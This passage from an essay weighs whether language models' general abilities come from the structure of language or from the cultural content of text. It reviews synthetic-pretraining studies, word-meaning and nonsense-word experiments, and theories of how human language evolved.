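*Procedural Pretraining* tried a wider range of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, reversing it or removing duplicates. In one test, a small network had to find the value that went with a given label among 30 pairs. Training it first on brackets raised its accuracy from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols within the training sequences removed the benefits. Larger models that first trained on 2 to 10 million tokens of the best patterns reached the usual prediction error with 55% of the natural-language text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

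Formal logic is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) collected 247 rules of inference, including the rule that "P implies Q" and "P" give "Q". Their software picked a conclusion and worked backward to premises that would prove it. The model received the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far, and had to produce the next step. The software also renamed the symbols at random so the model could not rely on particular letters.

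A model with 254 million weights trained first on 2.5 billion tokens of logic, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. It averaged 87.4% on 17 tasks, which included changing the forms of words and answering questions about a passage. The average was 77.3% for a model with no first stage, 80.3% for one that began with brackets, and 76.8% for one that began with sorting and similar algorithms. The logic model reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with no first stage. But its perplexity was only 1% lower than that model's, the same improvement as from brackets.

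The ten-point lead probably overstates the benefit. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage reached 80%, so they would have dropped any task that only the ordinary model learned well. They also ran each full experiment just once.

Logic is also a poor example of structure without culture. People worked out the rules of inference over many centuries, and some of the 247 rules belong to a tradition that began with Aristotle. Symbolic proofs therefore carry cultural content even though they use no natural language, and if training on them helps, defenders of the content explanation can cite the result as support. Automata are a cleaner test because their rules are random.

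### Which parts of the network carry the benefit

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward parts store most of a model's facts. Lee and colleagues reset different parts of their network to random values after the automaton stage. Resetting attention removed more of that stage's benefit than resetting any other part. In training on web pages, the network did better with its feed-forward parts reset than with them kept.

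The network trained on automata also had 22 times as many heads that behaved like induction heads as an untrained network. Ordinary training on text produces induction heads too, so the automata may just have produced them sooner.

In this setup, the benefit of the automaton stage depended on the particular pattern of weights it produced, not just on their general range. Lee and colleagues tested this by starting a model with 400 million weights from random values that had the same simple statistics as the automaton-trained weights. Its perplexity was 17.77, hardly better than the 17.83 of an ordinary model, while the real automaton stage gave 16.32.

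*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), which returns to training on music before text, also attributes the benefit to the attention weights. *Procedural Pretraining* found the same for pure code, but found that the feed-forward parts mattered more for natural language. This is puzzling if those parts mainly store facts, since a sorted list contains no facts about the world. The studies used different patterns, which may explain the disagreement.

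It is also unclear what the attention heads learn. Hu and colleagues identified the half of a network's heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training on text, the network did better on BLiMP with only those heads than with the same number chosen at random. They concluded that training on brackets prepares a network to represent the hierarchical structure of sentences.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, dispute this. They compared models with and without a bracket stage in 12 combinations of model size and text. The brackets gave a stable improvement on BLiMP in only one combination, but in all 12 they made models better at predicting a list of nouns that had already appeared in the text. Automata, which have no nested structure, helped about as much as brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues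 conclude that useful patterns teach a model to retrieve something from a specific earlier position.

This account fits the early result that crossing pairs prepare a network for Spanish as well as nested ones do. It also fits their finding that removing duplicates, which requires knowing whether a symbol has appeared but not where, lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points. However, removing duplicates was one of the most useful exercises in *Procedural Pretraining*, and copying `123123`, which requires retrieval from a specific position, made prediction worse in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Retrieval is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation.

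### Whether the head start lasts

A small early advantage could disappear once a model has trained on enough text. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with models of up to 7 billion weights and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training on brackets first raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points for models with 3 billion weights and by 0.6 points for the model with 7 billion. On one mixture of text, a 3-billion-weight model that began with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while a model without the bracket stage scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket stage took about 1% of the computation, so it would save much more computation than it used.

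Stern and colleagues are more skeptical. They repeated one of the automaton experiments and found that training on automata first improved perplexity by 5.4%. But making the random starting values of the embeddings fifty times smaller improved a model trained only on text by 9.0%, and with that change, the model trained first on automata no longer had any advantage. At least in this setup, training on automata seems to have compensated for badly chosen starting values. The researchers did not retune the amount of automaton data after the change, so a small benefit may remain.

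With better starting values, training on brackets and automata still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, which is about as much language as a child hears. By a billion tokens, the benefit had disappeared. When Stern and colleagues gave models equal computation, so that training on patterns left less for text, the patterns never improved prediction of text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating that text worked better than switching to brackets or automata.

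Models also began to get worse at predicting brackets and automata as soon as training on text started. When patterns instead made up 5% of the data throughout training, the models kept the skill, but this did not reliably help them predict text.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. Yamaguchi and colleagues rely on benchmark scores and Stern and colleagues mainly on prediction error, but Stern and colleagues found little consistent benefit on benchmarks either. Their largest models were smaller, at 881 million weights, though trained on 50 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting values, and for most comparisons they ran each model only once. Until someone repeats the large experiments with different starting values, it is reasonable to expect at most a small benefit for models trained on plenty of text.

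### Whether structure matters more than meaning

Lee and colleagues propose that text is good training data because of its "underlying structure, rather than its semantics". If they are right, training on suitable data without meaning should give models most of the general abilities they get from text. That would favor sequence structure as the source of these abilities over both language itself and the human culture recorded in text.

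Their experiments do not test this, because every model later trained on a lot of real data. The models trained on web pages saw about 55 tokens of text for each automaton token. The researchers also could not simply replace the text with more automata. With ten states per cell, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of automaton data, although with two states it was still growing at the largest amount they tried. When they trained a model on automata alone and tested it on web text recoded as automaton tokens, its predictions improved slightly at first, but the gain did not last.

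The benefit of the bracket stage also depends on the kind of text that follows it. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed all web pages from one mixture, leaving only code and mathematics, the benefit fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Code and mathematics are highly structured, but they contain little about the everyday situations that many of the benchmarks describe.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) distinguishes regularities that help with prediction almost anywhere from facts that happen to be true of a particular world. In its experiments, one network generated training data for another, both starting from random weights. Prediction of natural data improved, although neither network had trained on any. But a network cannot learn from data generated this way that spiders have eight legs, because the data do not depend on that fact.

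Training on abstract patterns may thus help a network learn how to use earlier tokens, while text supplies the facts and most of the methods. This modest version of the hypothesis is compatible with the view that general abilities come from recorded culture, and also with the view that they come from language itself, because the models learned all their English from the text.

Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain a model entirely on synthetic patterns and then teach it meaning from a small, carefully chosen collection of text. If such a model matched an ordinary one across many subjects, that would be much stronger evidence for their hypothesis than a 6% improvement in perplexity. The size of the collection would matter, because a few billion well-chosen tokens could still include thousands of textbooks.

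## Why form and content cannot be cleanly separated

Any text that teaches a language also teaches some of what its speakers know. This is a difficulty both for the four matched models described earlier and for the hope of teaching a pattern-trained model meaning from a small collection of text.

### Words as inventions

Lupyan et al. argue that a vocabulary is a stock of inherited abstractions, not just a set of labels for categories that anyone would notice, such as dogs and rain. If they are right, everyone who learns the words also learns the categories, and can then combine them in new ways. On this view, a network that gets good at predicting text has to learn a compressed model of the world as people see it, as well as which words follow which, because that view of the world produced the text.

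Part of the evidence comes from experiments on people. People learn named categories more easily than unnamed ones, even when their other experience of both is the same. People who lose language as adults may have trouble attending to a single feature, such as the color that cherries and bricks share.

Their main example is number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) studied the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon. They set out spools of thread one at a time and asked how many there were. Everyone called a single spool "hói". But when the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, some speakers used "hói" for as many as six. So the word seems to mean something like "few", and Pirahã apparently has no word even for exactly one.

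The researchers then showed people some spools and asked them to put out the same number of balloons.

| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even line, left in view | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular groups, left in view | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

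The Pirahã evidently understood that the numbers of balloons and spools had to match exactly, but they had trouble when they could not pair them directly. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities and do not create the idea of exact quantity.

The Pirahã may just have little occasion to count. To test this, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, in *Number without a language model* (2011), studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned neither Spanish nor a conventional sign language. (The "language model" in the title is a language to learn from, not a computer program.) These adults, known as homesigners, communicated with gestures they had made up. They had jobs and handled money.

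When a card showed three or fewer items, the homesigners always held up the right number of fingers. With more than three, they were exactly right only 44% of the time, even with no time limit. On matching tasks like those given to the Pirahã, they were right 33% of the time for sets larger than three. Hearing Nicaraguans with no schooling scored 91%, and deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%. The homesigners did understand that every set has an exact number. They changed their gesture when the experimenter removed an object from a box but nearly always kept it when she only stirred the contents.

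Living among people who count was therefore not enough to give these four people a reliable way of counting. But Spaepen and colleagues leave open whether a tally system or an abacus could have replaced the missing words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites evidence that other strategies can work. In one study, Australian children whose languages lack words for high exact numbers used spatial strategies and did as well on exact-number tasks as English-speaking children from Melbourne.

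Number words are one good tool for working with exact quantities, though probably not the only one. They belong to both vocabulary and culture, so a text that taught all of ordinary English would also teach counting. The "competence only" model would therefore always contain some cultural content.

This overlap is limited, because a subject's vocabulary contains many of its basic ideas but few of its worked solutions. For example, knowing the word "antibiotic" does not tell a doctor which one to prescribe.

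### Facts in word statistics

Ordinary words also carry facts, because people learn much of a word's meaning from the words that appear near it, which is called distributional meaning. Suppose someone counts how often three words appear near four others in a small collection of text, with these invented results.

| | sour | juice | yellow | burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| lime | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
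| coal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A common way to compare two rows, u and v, is

similarity = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² · √Σ vᵢ²),

which is 1 when the rows have the same proportions and 0 when they have no neighbors in common. "Lemon" and "lime" score 0.89, while "lemon" and "coal" score 0.06. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) describes the result as a space in which words from similar contexts lie close together. Language models learn their lists of numbers by predicting words instead of counting them, but they too rely on the contexts in which words appear.

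The row for "lemon" in a language model's embedding table helps the model use the word correctly, and it also records that lemons are sour and yellow. The model doesn't store the word's meaning separately from these facts.

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a text with another of the same grammatical type. "The lemon tasted sour" might become "The treaty melted wooden". This keeps the grammar and removes the facts, but it also removes the word meanings, since nobody could learn from such a text what a lemon is. The procedure therefore separates grammar from content, but not linguistic competence as a whole, which includes word meaning.

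Text even carries information about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, musical notes, tastes and other stimuli from descriptions, such as the numerical codes that web pages use for colors. The best correlations with people's ratings were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for color. They were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), although people agreed only moderately with one another about consonants (0.63). A plot of GPT-4's color ratings formed a color wheel.

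GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. But its lead over the other models was about the same for color as for pitch, taste and consonants, so Marjieh and colleagues credit richer text for the improvement. The correlation was still 0.79 when they replaced the color codes with color names, and 0.53 when they gave GPT-4 only words that people associate with each color. GPT-4's color categories also varied by language. In Russian, it divided what English speakers call blue into *golubój* for lighter shades and *sínij* for darker ones, much as Russian speakers do.

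These results may not come from everyday word use alone, because the training text also includes color charts and books on music theory. GPT-4's explanations of its ratings for notes an octave apart mentioned the octave in 10 of 13 cases, so those ratings may draw on music theory in the training text. The result for word associations is harder to explain this way.

People born blind can learn a good deal about color from ordinary conversation and reading. They know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In a study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's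 Conceptual Representations*, however, most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use color when sorting them into groups.

Word meanings and facts are hard to separate in training text because models can learn both from the same sentences. This is true even if language and concepts rely on separate mechanisms, as the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova argues they probably do in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, 2025). Separate mechanisms can still develop from the same text, as with formal and functional competence.

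### Grammar and transmission

Learning and transmission shape even grammar, which seems the part of language least likely to depend on culture. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith demonstrated this in 2008 with an experiment on iterated learning, in which each person learns from the output of the one before. They first gave random made-up names to 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colors and three kinds of movement.

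The first participant studied about half of the pictures with their names, then had to name all 27. Those answers, including mistakes and guesses, became the language the next participant studied, and so on through ten people. The participants did not know they were passing on a language.

The languages became easier to learn, but largely because many pictures came to share a name. In one of them, everything that moved sideways was "tuge". In a second version of the experiment, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing a language on. Words with meaningful parts then emerged without anyone designing them. In one language, the beginning of a word indicated the color and the ending indicated the movement. A participant who has seen only half the pictures can name the others correctly only if the names follow a rule, so names that follow rules are more likely to be passed on.

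The grammar came to match the ways the pictures varied, so someone who mastered it would also learn that any color can go with any movement in this small world. But that is very little content. The experiment shows that grammar can have a cultural history, which is different from containing facts and methods. The participants also already spoke languages whose words have parts. Grammar therefore remains the easiest part of language to separate from cultural content.

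### Recovering meaning from nonsense words

Form can also reveal content that someone has tried to remove. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in various passages with invented ones. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed", and small words such as "the" and "for". One passage came from a sports report published the day of the test, so no model could have trained on it. Its altered version said that a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated as 88 receptions for 884 yards. In a passage from an unpublished story, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

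The most extreme test replaced every content word in a passage about American law with BLANK, so that it began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any". Gemini 3 Pro still produced a passage explaining that federal law overrides state law, and even named Massachusetts as the example state. The original appeared in a 2020 paper, so it may have been in Gemini's training data. But Gemini wrote about warnings on cigarette packages where the original discussed hearing aid labels, so it did not simply reproduce the text.

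The mistakes suggest that the models kept the outline of each passage and filled the gaps with something plausible, not that sentence structure determines content. In the sports report, Gemini replaced the Steelers and the Dolphins with the Giants and the Eagles, and changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to years of steady growth. Another passage asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated it as a question about the seasoning MSG. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

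Probability theory describes how this can work:

P(content | form) ∝ P(form | content) × P(content).

P(form | content) measures how well a possible meaning fits the words that remain, and P(content) measures how plausible that meaning was beforehand. The numbers 88 and 884 would fit a sale of 88 boxes for 884 dollars, but a model trained on thousands of football reports will give more probability to receptions and yards, especially when the rest of the passage sounds like sports news. The word "Netherlands" makes Dutch food more plausible and MSG less so.

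Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call the structure of a passage a fingerprint. The comparison fits because a fingerprint identifies only someone already on file. The invented words probably provided little information about the content. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds that language models show little of people's sensitivity to hints within made-up words, such as the "gl" that "glitter" and "glow" share. The content must have come mostly from what the models had already learned, and the form indicated which part of it to use.

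Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept that o3 used its knowledge of Dutch food. They argue that language models can make sense of such passages only because the models do not separate content from process, unlike a calculator, which adds any two numbers by the same procedure. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a similar claim about everyday reasoning in both people and models, because the right answer to an everyday problem usually depends on its details. This is plausible, but as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out, almost anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be as abstract as one likes.

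A better test of what form can do would use content that the model lacks. For example, researchers could give a nonsense-word passage about smartphones to a model trained only on text from before smartphones existed. If the model worked out that the passage described a portable device for sending messages and taking pictures, form would have done more than help it select from stored knowledge.

### Why percentages mislead

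Even if researchers could build all four matched models, they might not be able to say what percentage of general ability comes from language. Suppose the models earned these invented scores on a test of general ability.

| Training data | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Neither competence nor content | 10 |
| Competence only | 20 |
| Content only | 15 |
| Both | 70 |

Competence and content together raise the model's score by 60 points, from 10 to 70. If competence is counted first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, a gain of 10 points. If it is counted after content, it raises the score from 15 to 70, a gain of 55. Competence therefore accounts for either 17% or 92% of the same model's improvement, depending on the order in which the two are counted.

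Averaging the two orders gives competence (10 + 55) / 2 = 32.5 points and content (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value, and it has the attractive property that the shares add up to 60. But it is a convention and not a discovery about the model. To see why, consider how much of the improvement appears only when both causes are present:

70 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 45 points.

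Averaging splits these 45 points equally. One could also split them in proportion to what each cause produces alone, which is 10 points for competence and 5 for content. Competence would then get 40 of the 60 points and content the other 20. No further experiment could show which split is correct, because neither cause produced any of the 45 points without the other.

The size of this interaction also depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. If the model with both competence and content had scored 30, adding the two effects would leave an interaction of 5 points. But competence alone doubles the score and content alone multiplies it by 1.5, so multiplying the effects gives 30 and leaves no interaction.

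A percentage would not always be misleading. If the model with only competence had scored 65, competence would have added 55 points and content 5, whichever came first, and it would be fair to say that ability came mostly from competence. The invented scores show that a percentage is misleading when the causes interact strongly, but they can't show whether the causes do so in real models.

### Varying one cause by degree

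Researchers can study causes even when they cannot separate them completely. A plant needs both water and light to grow, but a gardener can still find out whether a particular plant needs more water. Similarly, researchers can make small changes to training text, as the vintage and simplification experiments do.

In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, some of whom could count much higher than others. On a matching task, participants switched from exact answers to estimates at or before the highest number they could count to. Because they all belonged to the same population, broad cultural differences cannot explain the result. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this for Awetý, which has twenty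 number words. Awetý speakers did about as well as Portuguese speakers on non-verbal tasks with numbers up to twenty. The study did not test larger numbers, so it cannot show whether Awetý speakers become less exact beyond twenty.

Pitt and colleagues consider their result unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact number concepts possible. The result is good evidence that counting matters, although people who can count higher may also have had more practice with numbers. But it cannot separate language from culture, because people who learn to count higher learn both more words and more of a cultural method.

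Varying a cause by degree also does not rescue the percentages. Let c be the amount of competence in the invented example and k the amount of content, each running from 0 to 1. The simplest formula that fits all four scores is

score = 10 + 10c + 5k + 45ck.

Raising c by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (10 + 45k) points, which is 1 point for a model with no content (k = 0) and 5.5 points for a model with all of it (k = 1). An experiment can measure either effect accurately, but the contribution of competence has no single value because it depends on k. The results of a study of small models trained on children's stories may therefore differ from those of a study of models trained on most of the web, even if both are correct.

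Several narrower questions still have definite answers. One is whether a model of a given size, trained on a given mixture, would gain more from clearer wording or from text on another subject. Another is whether a model learns more from the same proofs in English than in symbols, which would test both Lupyan et al.'s claim that language is a useful code and Rothschild's argument about compression. Researchers can also study one set of words at a time. For instance, they could train a model on text with every numeral above three replaced by "many", then teach it new symbols for larger numbers and measure how quickly it learns to keep track of exact quantities.

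## Language in human evolution: innate faculty or channel for culture

Language is also hard to separate from culture in theories of human evolution, which differ on where the capacity for language came from and why it mattered.

### Three accounts

Berwick and Chomsky (2010), in *The Biolinguistic Program*, argue that the core of language is an inborn operation called Merge, which takes two items and forms the set containing them. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, an essay that Berwick and Chomsky co-wrote, give this example:

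Merge(the, apples) = {the, apples}

Merge(ate, {the, apples}) = {ate, {the, apples}}

Because Merge can work on its own output, anyone who has it can build expressions of any length. Berwick and Chomsky suggest that a minor mutation produced it in one person in East Africa, perhaps 75,000 years ago. In their account, that person had nobody to talk to but could combine concepts into complex thoughts and plan better. The mutation then spread through a small group, and people connected this inner language to speech only later.

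Berwick and Chomsky's main evidence comes from sentences such as "Guess what John is eating". Listeners understand "what" as the object of "eating", although it isn't pronounced there. On their analysis, the speaker's mind builds "what John is eating what", and the speaker pronounces only the first "what". This saves the speaker work, but the listener has to figure out where the missing "what" belongs. They say that all languages favor the speaker in this conflict, which suggests that language did not evolve for communication.

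Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural language and natural selection*, accept that much of grammar is inborn but argue that it evolved gradually by natural selection for communication. They compare grammar to the eye, since both have many parts that work together, and hold that only natural selection can produce such complex design. Grammar would have helped foragers explain whether a distant place had "animals that you can eat or animals that can eat you". Even a crude grammar would have been useful, since listeners can make sense of "skid crash hospital". Pinker, in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, adds that knowledge is unusually good to trade because someone who explains how to fish, for example, still knows how afterward.

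*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that people are not clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. It emphasizes cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that improve over generations beyond what one person could invent. Language is one of several ways to learn from others, along with watching and imitating. *Why Possibly Language Evolved* (Richerson and Boyd, 2010) describes language as part of this cultural adaptation, which genes and culture shaped together.

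| Account | Where the capacity for language came from | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Berwick and Chomsky | A mutation that produced Merge | It made complex thought possible |
| Pinker and Bloom | Gradual selection for grammar | It let people share knowledge and manage social life |
| Boyd and colleagues | Genes and culture evolving together | It helped culture accumulate |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different columns of the table. Berwick and Chomsky mainly explain where the capacity came from, while Boyd and colleagues mainly explain why people came to live almost everywhere on Earth. A single mutation could have produced Merge even if Merge's greatest benefit was that parents could tell their children which plants were poisonous. On why language mattered, Berwick and Chomsky are closest to the form explanation, and Boyd and colleagues are closest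 to the content explanation.

### One mutation or many

Pinker and Bloom cite a calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that a gene variant giving its carriers 1% more offspring rises from 0.1% to 99.9% of a population in a little over 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years at 25 years per generation. This is well within the time they allow for language to evolve, which is at least several hundred thousand years. Berwick and Chomsky allow only about 50,000 years, so on their account Merge must have given a larger advantage or started in a very small group.

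A useful mutation can also disappear by chance. If its carrier passes on an average of 1.01 copies, the probability of passing on none is about

e^(−1.01) = 36%.

Berwick and Chomsky accept this risk and think it may help explain why language evolved only once. A mutation with a huge benefit is more likely to spread if it occurs, but much less likely to occur. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020) weighs these two probabilities and concludes that language more probably evolved through several mutations with moderate benefits.

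Berwick and Chomsky's best argument that Merge evolved in a single step is that it is too simple to have evolved in stages. In *All or nothing* (2019), a reply to critics, they defend this view but agree that an operation's formal simplicity does not generally reveal how many evolutionary steps it took. That concession weakens their argument, since an operation that can be written in one line might still need many genes to build.

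Some of the structure of language may not need its own genes. Scientific American's *The Cultural Origins of Language* describes computer simulations by Simon Kirby in which speakers learned random strings from one another and each generation added a little structure. His experiments with made-up names for pictures gave similar results. Pinker instead stresses how quickly children create grammar. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a complex sign language in little more than a decade. Younger children there learned from older ones, so Kirby's process may have contributed too. In either case, grammar seems much easier to recreate from scratch than a technology such as the kayak.

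### Apes, children and stone tools

If people are special mainly because they learn from others, young children should outperform apes at social tasks before they do at other tasks. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, while the social tasks included following a gaze and copying a solution.

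| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees and orangutans | 68% and 59% | 33% to 36% |

Children this young already talk, but they did no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks, which suggests that human children do not start with a large advantage in general intelligence. However, people raised the children and ran the tests. According to Scientific American, the psychologist Heidi Lyn found that chimpanzees at one research center understood pointing poorly, whereas all the bonobos that had learned to communicate with people through visual symbols understood it. Part of the gap in social skills may therefore come from upbringing.

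Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested the value of speech more directly in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015). They had 184 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from flint, as toolmakers did about 2.5 million years ago. Some learners only examined finished flakes, and others watched a toolmaker. The rest had a teacher who could adjust their grip, use gestures or speak, depending on the group. Each learner then became the model or teacher for the next.

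Participants who watched someone make flakes did little better than those who only examined finished ones. Teaching improved performance, and teaching with speech improved it most, although the benefit shrank as the skill passed from person to person. All the participants already had a language and could think in it, whether or not they were allowed to speak, so the advantage of speech in this experiment must come from language as a way of passing on knowledge.

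The experiment doesn't show that early toolmakers talked. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that people can learn to make stone tools by imitation alone, so they don't count the tools as evidence of language. Their argument is compatible with the experiment, since speech can make teaching faster without being essential. Morgan and colleagues themselves suggest that the earliest toolmakers relied on imitation or something like it, which would help explain why their tools changed so little for about 700,000 years.

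### Explorers without local knowledge

Boyd and colleagues describe what the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic had to know to survive a winter. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They kept boots waterproof by sewing them with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. A hunter waited at a seal's breathing hole, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the opening moved.

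In 1846, ice trapped John Franklin's British expedition near King William Island, where Inuit had lived for centuries. The crew had a large library and had set out with food for three years, yet all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Inuit how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his crew.

Franklin's men had language, intelligence and a good deal of culture, but not the culture they needed to survive in the Arctic. Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough, and the same is true of language. The comparison with the Inuit is imperfect, because the expedition had more than a hundred men to feed in a place where Inuit groups were small. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened the men.

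A better case comes from the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. For about 40 years, the survivors had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or fishing spears of the usual kind. They still had their language and could remember and talk about these tools, but that wasn't enough to recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, so the tools had evidently still been useful.

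### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich argued that their population was too small to maintain complex skills. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and the average skill changes each generation by

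Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. Most learners do worse than their model, but a lucky few do better, and a larger population contains more of them. Skill therefore improves only if

N > exp(α/β − 0.577).

A population needs about 620 learners to keep a fairly simple skill with α/β = 7, and about 4,550 to keep a harder one with α/β = 9. An island with 4,000 people, roughly Henrich's figure for Tasmania, would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second.

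Krist Vaesen and colleagues dispute this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They point out that children in many societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert available. They also cite studies of hunter-gatherers in which the number and complexity of tools depend on the environment, not population size. The Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

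In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten island societies and found support for the population theory. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Ten societies are too few to settle the dispute, and population size may matter more on islands than elsewhere. Tasmania is weaker evidence than the Polar Inuit case, because nobody brought back the lost tools to see whether people still wanted them.

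### Language for thought or for communication

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson conclude in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that language serves mainly to communicate. They cite evidence that people can reason after losing language and that the brain's language areas show little activity during many kinds of thinking. They add that some people with intellectual disabilities speak well but reason poorly, so language is not sufficient for complex thought either. They also argue that languages are efficient for communication. For example, common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together.

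This efficiency conflicts with Berwick and Chomsky's claim that languages give the listener's needs the lowest priority. Leaving a "what" unpronounced makes a question harder to interpret but also shorter. Pinker notes that whatever makes speaking easier tends to make listening harder, so a shared code has to be a compromise between the two. One awkward construction therefore doesn't show that communication was secondary. Pinker also asks why a language meant for thought would need word order or sounds at all. Berwick and Chomsky attribute both to language's later connection with speech.

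Lupyan et al. object that Fedorenko and colleagues underestimate what language does for thought. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Some adults with aphasia do poorly on nonverbal reasoning tests. In experiments, interfering with healthy people's use of language makes it harder for them to learn rules.

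These findings don't all support the same conclusion. The deaf children may lack learned knowledge as well as language. A stroke that causes aphasia may also damage nearby brain areas with other functions. The interference experiments are the best evidence that language helps during thinking itself, because the participants keep everything they have learned. They show that language can help with some tasks, but not that complex thought depends on it.

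Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "language". Fedorenko and colleagues mean a system such as English, which aphasia can take away, while Berwick and Chomsky mean Merge. Berwick and Chomsky could say that a person with aphasia who still plays chess has lost the connection to speech but kept the inner language. This reply protects their theory from the evidence, but unless they can specify what a person without Merge would be unable to think, studies of aphasia can't support the theory either.

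### Why technology came so late

Berwick and Chomsky estimate that people had fully modern language by 50,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. If language gave people the means to reason about anything, their accumulating so little technology for so long is puzzling. *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* (Lieberman, 2015) argues that language evolved over millions of years, and an earlier date for language would make the delay longer.

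The apparent slowness of early technological change is partly an illusion, because stone survives much better than clothing, nets or knowledge of animals. Boyd and colleagues note that people reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Nobody could have lived in the Arctic without warm, well-made clothes. Still, technological change accelerated greatly in the last 12,000 years, probably not because the language faculty improved. Berwick and Chomsky say that a baby from a Stone Age tribe in the Amazon, if raised in Boston, would develop just like any other child there. Pinker and Bloom add that the grammars of industrial societies are no more complex than those of hunter-gatherers.

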